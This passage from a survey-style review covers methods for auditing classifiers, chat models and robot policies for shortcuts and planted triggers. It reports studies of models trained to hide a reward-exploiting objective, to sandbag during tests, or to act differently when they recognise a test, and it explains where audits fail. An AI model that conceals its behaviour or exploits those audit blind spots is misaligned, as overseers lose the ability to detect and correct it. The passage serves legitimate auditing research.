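Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three spurious signals: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. In one task, they pasted the tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. They counted a model as faulty if adding a signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into the class paired with that signal. In a sound model, the figure was below 10% for every signal.

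Each model's importance maps were compared with an ideal map that marks only the tag. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the maps of faulty dog-breed classifiers scored 0.71 to 0.88, depending on the mapping method, and the maps of sound classifiers, which ignored the tag, scored 0.73 to 0.81. Because these ranges overlap, a viewer who saw the tag highlighted could learn almost nothing about whether the model used it.

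In the same study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a classifier for use. Without explanations, the faulty model got a median rating of 4. Among people who didn't know about the possible shortcuts, each of three kinds of explanation lowered this to 3, the midpoint of the scale. One of the three also lowered the rating of the sound model from 4 to 3. The faulty model's median rating fell to 2 only among people who knew about the possible shortcuts and saw how strongly the model responded to named concepts. *Post hoc* explanations were therefore most useful for confirming a suspicion. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes that this is true in general and argues that some explanations may reveal shortcuts the user doesn't suspect.

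In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in an image classifier. A smiley sticker, for instance, made it label any picture a bullfrog. They tested nine methods that might reveal a trigger by generating or assembling images to provoke a chosen output. For each trigger, 100 people per method looked at the results and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. On average, people picked correctly no more than 50% of the time with any single method, and no method worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole image. Every question had a trigger to find, so the survey couldn't measure false alarms. Casper and colleagues add that planted triggers tend to be unusually strong associations, which may make them easier to find than real faults.

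### Text classifiers

An auditor can test only the shortcuts that someone proposes. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, give that job to a language model. It reads training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The pipeline then works in three steps:

1. It keeps patterns that go with a particular label in one part of the data and again in another part.
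2. It checks whether the trained classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
3. A language model edits the pattern out while preserving the meaning. The classifier counts as using the pattern if the label's probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

The main test used BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ravuru and Srivastava chose these models because earlier research had established which shortcuts each one uses; they planted none themselves. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten patterns in the data and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, although it had an odds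 ratio of 10 in the data. A strong correlation in the training data is therefore a reason to test a policy, but it doesn't show that the policy relies on it.

On a dataset of online comments with eight known identity groups, the pipeline found patterns for six and missed "male" and "female". A simpler search based on word statistics found none of the eight.

Film reviews provided a check for false alarms. Words of praise go with positive reviews because praise is what the task measures, so these patterns aren't shortcuts. The pipeline tested 13 of them on BERT and correctly confirmed none as shortcuts. The editing step could still cause false alarms. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, six had changed the correct label. A sound model should respond to such a change, so in the worst case those six edits would lower the average probability by 6 points, twice the threshold.

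### Chat models

Chat models pose an extra difficulty because developers can train them to deny a fault. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward and trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams who didn't know the objective found it. Four teams are too few to estimate a success rate, and people can't repeat the exercise once they know the objective.

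Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They made 56 models, four for each of 14 planted behaviours. One behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, so the user's employer was a cue. The auditor, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then named ten possible behaviours. An audit succeeded if any of the ten was right.

With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by giving the model many pieces of plain text to continue, outside the chat format. Tools that read or altered the model's internals helped with some models but did worse overall than the best tools that used only inputs and outputs. One tool that altered internals to make models more honest lowered success to 22.3%. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor pursued these false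 leads.

The right tool can reveal a variable that nobody listed, such as the employer cue. The auditor rarely found this cue by chatting with the model. When another tool made the model write the *user's* side of the conversation, it generated users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this evidence, the auditor identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another.

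Success also depended on how developers had trained the models. It averaged 51.3% across the tools for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest, where no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. These figures don't measure false alarms, because every model had a planted behaviour and nine wrong guesses carried no penalty.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included sound models as well as flawed ones. Two of its five models concealed some of their ability during tests, and the other three had only harmless quirks. After 160 person-hours without retraining the models, the auditors had caught one of the two flawed models and wrongly flagged all three sound ones. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain, they classified two of the five correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. The sample is too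 small to estimate error rates, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, but it shows that a success rate measured only on flawed models can easily mislead, because it leaves out false alarms.

### Policies

The best detection rates for policies come from games between two simulated robots. In *PolicyCleanse*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) planted triggers that made a robot fail when its opponent performed a certain sequence of movements. Their auditor could run the robot in the simulator but couldn't see its policy's weights. The method trains a new opponent that is rewarded when the robot does badly, then checks whether the robot's performance collapses.

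The test for each game included 50 robots with a trigger and 50 without. The method classified every robot correctly when run from several random starting points, but with a single starting point it found only about 80% of the triggers in three of the games.

In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) replaced the trained opponent with a tree search that tries sequences of movements and spends more effort on those that have already lowered the robot's reward. They also tested a policy that manages a simulated mobile network. The table shows the share of searches that found a planted trigger within 1,000 episodes.

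| How the auditor searched | Ant-like robots | Humanoid robots | Network, responsive to trigger | Network, rarely responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random actions | 58.6% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Trained opponent (*PolicyCleanse*) | 59.5% | 60.9% | 94.9% | 12.1% |
| Tree search (*Plan2Cleanse*) | 94.6% | 99.7% | 93.6% | 73.5% |

The tree search found no triggers in sound policies. The row for ordinary play is a reason not to approve a policy just because it performs well in normal use.

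Both methods look for low reward, so they would miss the sensor-wetting controller, whose bursts earn more reward than watering the lawn. Chen and colleagues let the auditor search for any harmful outcome, such as a robot falling over. A search for a dry lawn would expose the controller on the first dry morning, but the auditor would have to know that the lawn matters and be able to measure how dry it is.

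A planted trigger also differs from a shortcut that a policy learns by itself, though the two may have a lot in common. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes a multi-year programme by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, to detect planted triggers. The programme found that networks often develop similar weaknesses from coincidences in their training data, such as cows appearing on grass, and that some of its detection methods could help find those too. But methods that worked for images often failed for language, so detection rates for classifiers or chat models may not apply to policies.

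Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether people can identify a policy's goal from an explanation. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards: one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving and one for losing a life. 100 people saw explanations of an agent's decisions and guessed which reward it had learned from. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

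| Type of explanation | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of future rewards | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

When people used saliency maps, their most common answer was wrong for all four agents. With descriptions of the next action, their accuracy fell as their confidence rose.

### How much does a clean result rule out?

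Suppose a policy completes 1,000 independent rollouts without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% at p = 0.3%, so an auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.3%. For n rollouts without a failure, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to one in a million takes about three million rollouts.

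This limit applies only to the distribution the auditor tested. If all the failures come from one condition that is 100 times more common in deployment, a failure rate of 0.3% becomes 30%. If the condition never occurs in the simulator, the rollouts put no limit on how often the policy fails under it.

The same calculation applies to false alarms. A method that finds no trigger in 50 sound robots could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 5.8%. For *UNMASK*'s 13 patterns in film reviews, the upper limit is about 21%.

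Combinations of variables are a separate problem. Twenty variables with two values each have 760 two-way settings (190 pairs with four settings each), 9,120 three-way settings and more than a million complete combinations. Each rollout covers 190 two-way settings, so eight well-chosen rollouts can cover all 760. In the first, every variable is 0. Across the other seven, each variable is 1 in a different group of four rollouts. Any two of these groups overlap, and each contains a rollout that the other lacks, so every pair of variables takes all four settings.

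Eight rollouts would catch a policy that always fails under some two-way setting, but could easily miss one that fails only sometimes. If the auditor instead sets the variables at random in 1,000 rollouts, each two-way setting occurs about 250 times. If none of the rollouts fail, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate under any one of these settings is about 1.2%. A particular setting of ten variables would occur only about once.

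### Why audits miss a shortcut

The most basic cause of a miss is that nobody listed the variable. *UNMASK* reduces this risk by generating its own list, but it can only propose patterns that a short program can express, which excludes patterns such as a writing style. Participants in the study by Adebayo and colleagues had no list unless the researchers told them what to look for.

Some shortcuts work only when certain features appear together. One of the triggers Casper and colleagues planted was a green star that made the classifier label a wallet as an orangutan but had no such effect on other objects. The classifier had 1,000 object classes, so an auditor who pasted the star onto random images would choose a wallet about once in a thousand tries.

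Changing one cue at a time can also miss a policy's reliance on two cues when either is enough to trigger the same action. Suppose a sprinkler controller waters if the month is in the dry season *or* the grass looks brown. On a brown lawn in July, changing only the month or only the colour of the grass would not stop the watering, so each probe would suggest that the controller ignores the variable that was changed. Changing both at once would stop the watering. *UNMASK* removes patterns together when several occur in the same text, which catches such pairs but can overstate the effect of each pattern.

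A simulator may lack the spurious feature that a policy exploits in the real world. If an auditor tested the book-pulling robot in a simulator that showed only grey walls, even millions of episodes would not reveal how it responds to a white background. Chen and colleagues expect short simulated searches to work despite moderate inaccuracies in the simulator, but modeling the books' weight and friction more accurately would not add the missing white background.

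A policy can also rely on a regularity that exists only in the simulator. The Pong agents that relied on the position of the opponent's paddle, for example, would pass any test that left the game's program unchanged. Comparing recordings from the simulator and the real environment can reveal some of the differences between them, but only in quantities that appear in both sets of recordings.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, as Taylor and colleagues note of current language models. Its output may not mention that it recognised the test, as in the 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

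Even when the evidence is available, the auditor may misread it. In *AuditBench*, one model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of its transcripts described this directly, but auditors mistook it for flattery.

### Why sound policies fail audits

An auditor who tests many variables will get some false positives by chance. If none of the 760 two-way settings affects a policy, tests at the usual 5% significance level will flag about 38 of them. *UNMASK* adjusts its significance level for the number of tests and repeats each finding on new data, and an auditor can do the same with new rollouts.

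A change that disrupts the policy without revealing what it relies on can also cause false alarms. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited them in the wrong order, the agent kept following and lost reward, so it was using its partner as a cue. When they turned its view upside down instead, the agent got stuck near the top of the map, a failure that scores alone wouldn't distinguish from the first.

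Odd behaviour can also be harmless. The auditors in the study by Taylor and colleagues flagged sound models largely because of such quirks. Running the same tests on policies known to be sound would show how often this happens. A sound baseline is easier to get for policies than for chat models, because an auditor with a simulator can often train a comparison policy in an environment where the suspected coincidence never occurs.

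### How the methods compare

Of these methods, only the trigger searches have been tested for both detection rate and false alarms on more than a handful of policies. The best evidence for the others comes from a few known cases, idealised agents or systems other than policies.

| Method | Access needed | What it detects | What it can miss | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator tests | The policy and a simulator the auditor can change | Cues, and levers if the policy can adapt | Features the simulator lacks; untested combinations | Policies: the two maze agents; the sphere-visiting agent in *Goal Misgeneralization* |
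| Guided trigger search | The same, plus a measure of harm | Rare conditions that cause harm | Shortcuts that the measure of harm doesn't register | Policies: 73.5% to 99.7% of searches by Chen and colleagues succeeded, with no false alarms |
| Counterfactual probes | Control of the inputs and a view of the outputs | Cues at a single decision | Most levers; cues that back each other up | Language-model agents: the tag that triggered web searches. Text classifiers: Ravuru and Srivastava |
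| Visual explanations | The policy's outputs, and often its internals | Possible cues to test | Whether and how the policy uses them | Policies: people scored 50% of the maximum on understanding agents with counterfactual images in *GANterfactual-RL*, against 37% with saliency maps in an earlier study |
| Reconstruction from changed environments | A policy that adapts to described changes, and its utility function | Causal relations the policy acts on | Unlisted variables; weak or distant causes | Idealised agents: the right causal direction in about 90% of random environments |
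| Choices between goals, or Q-values | A policy that accepts goals, or its value estimates | What the policy expects its actions to do | Which goals it pursues by itself | Small environments: a mean error of 0.031 in the extracted probabilities |
| Swaps and edits of internal activity | The network's weights and suitable inputs | Internal variables that control an action | Variables that never change; a flexible map can also fit a false model | Policies: edits changed a box's route in 80.6% of Sokoban levels |
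| Audits by an AI agent | Chat, and sometimes the weights | Hidden behaviours nobody has specified | Behaviours the model has learned to conceal | Chat models: 35.5% success with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, in tests by Sheshadri and colleagues |
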